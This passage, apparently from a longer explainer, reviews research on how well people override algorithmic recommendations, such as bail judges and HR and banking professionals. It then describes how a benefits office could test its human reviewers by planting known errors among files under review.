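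Later studies suggest that such results depend heavily on who does the overriding. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Those who did better seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Does Human Oversight Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes?* (2025), tested 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

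Most of this research concerns people who see a recommendation while making the original decision. A reviewer at the benefits office has more time, a specific objection and new evidence, so she may do better. Her office can test this by adding old claims with known errors to the files under review, without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers correct 28 of 40 such errors, they catch about 70%. The office also needs to include sound decisions, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every error.
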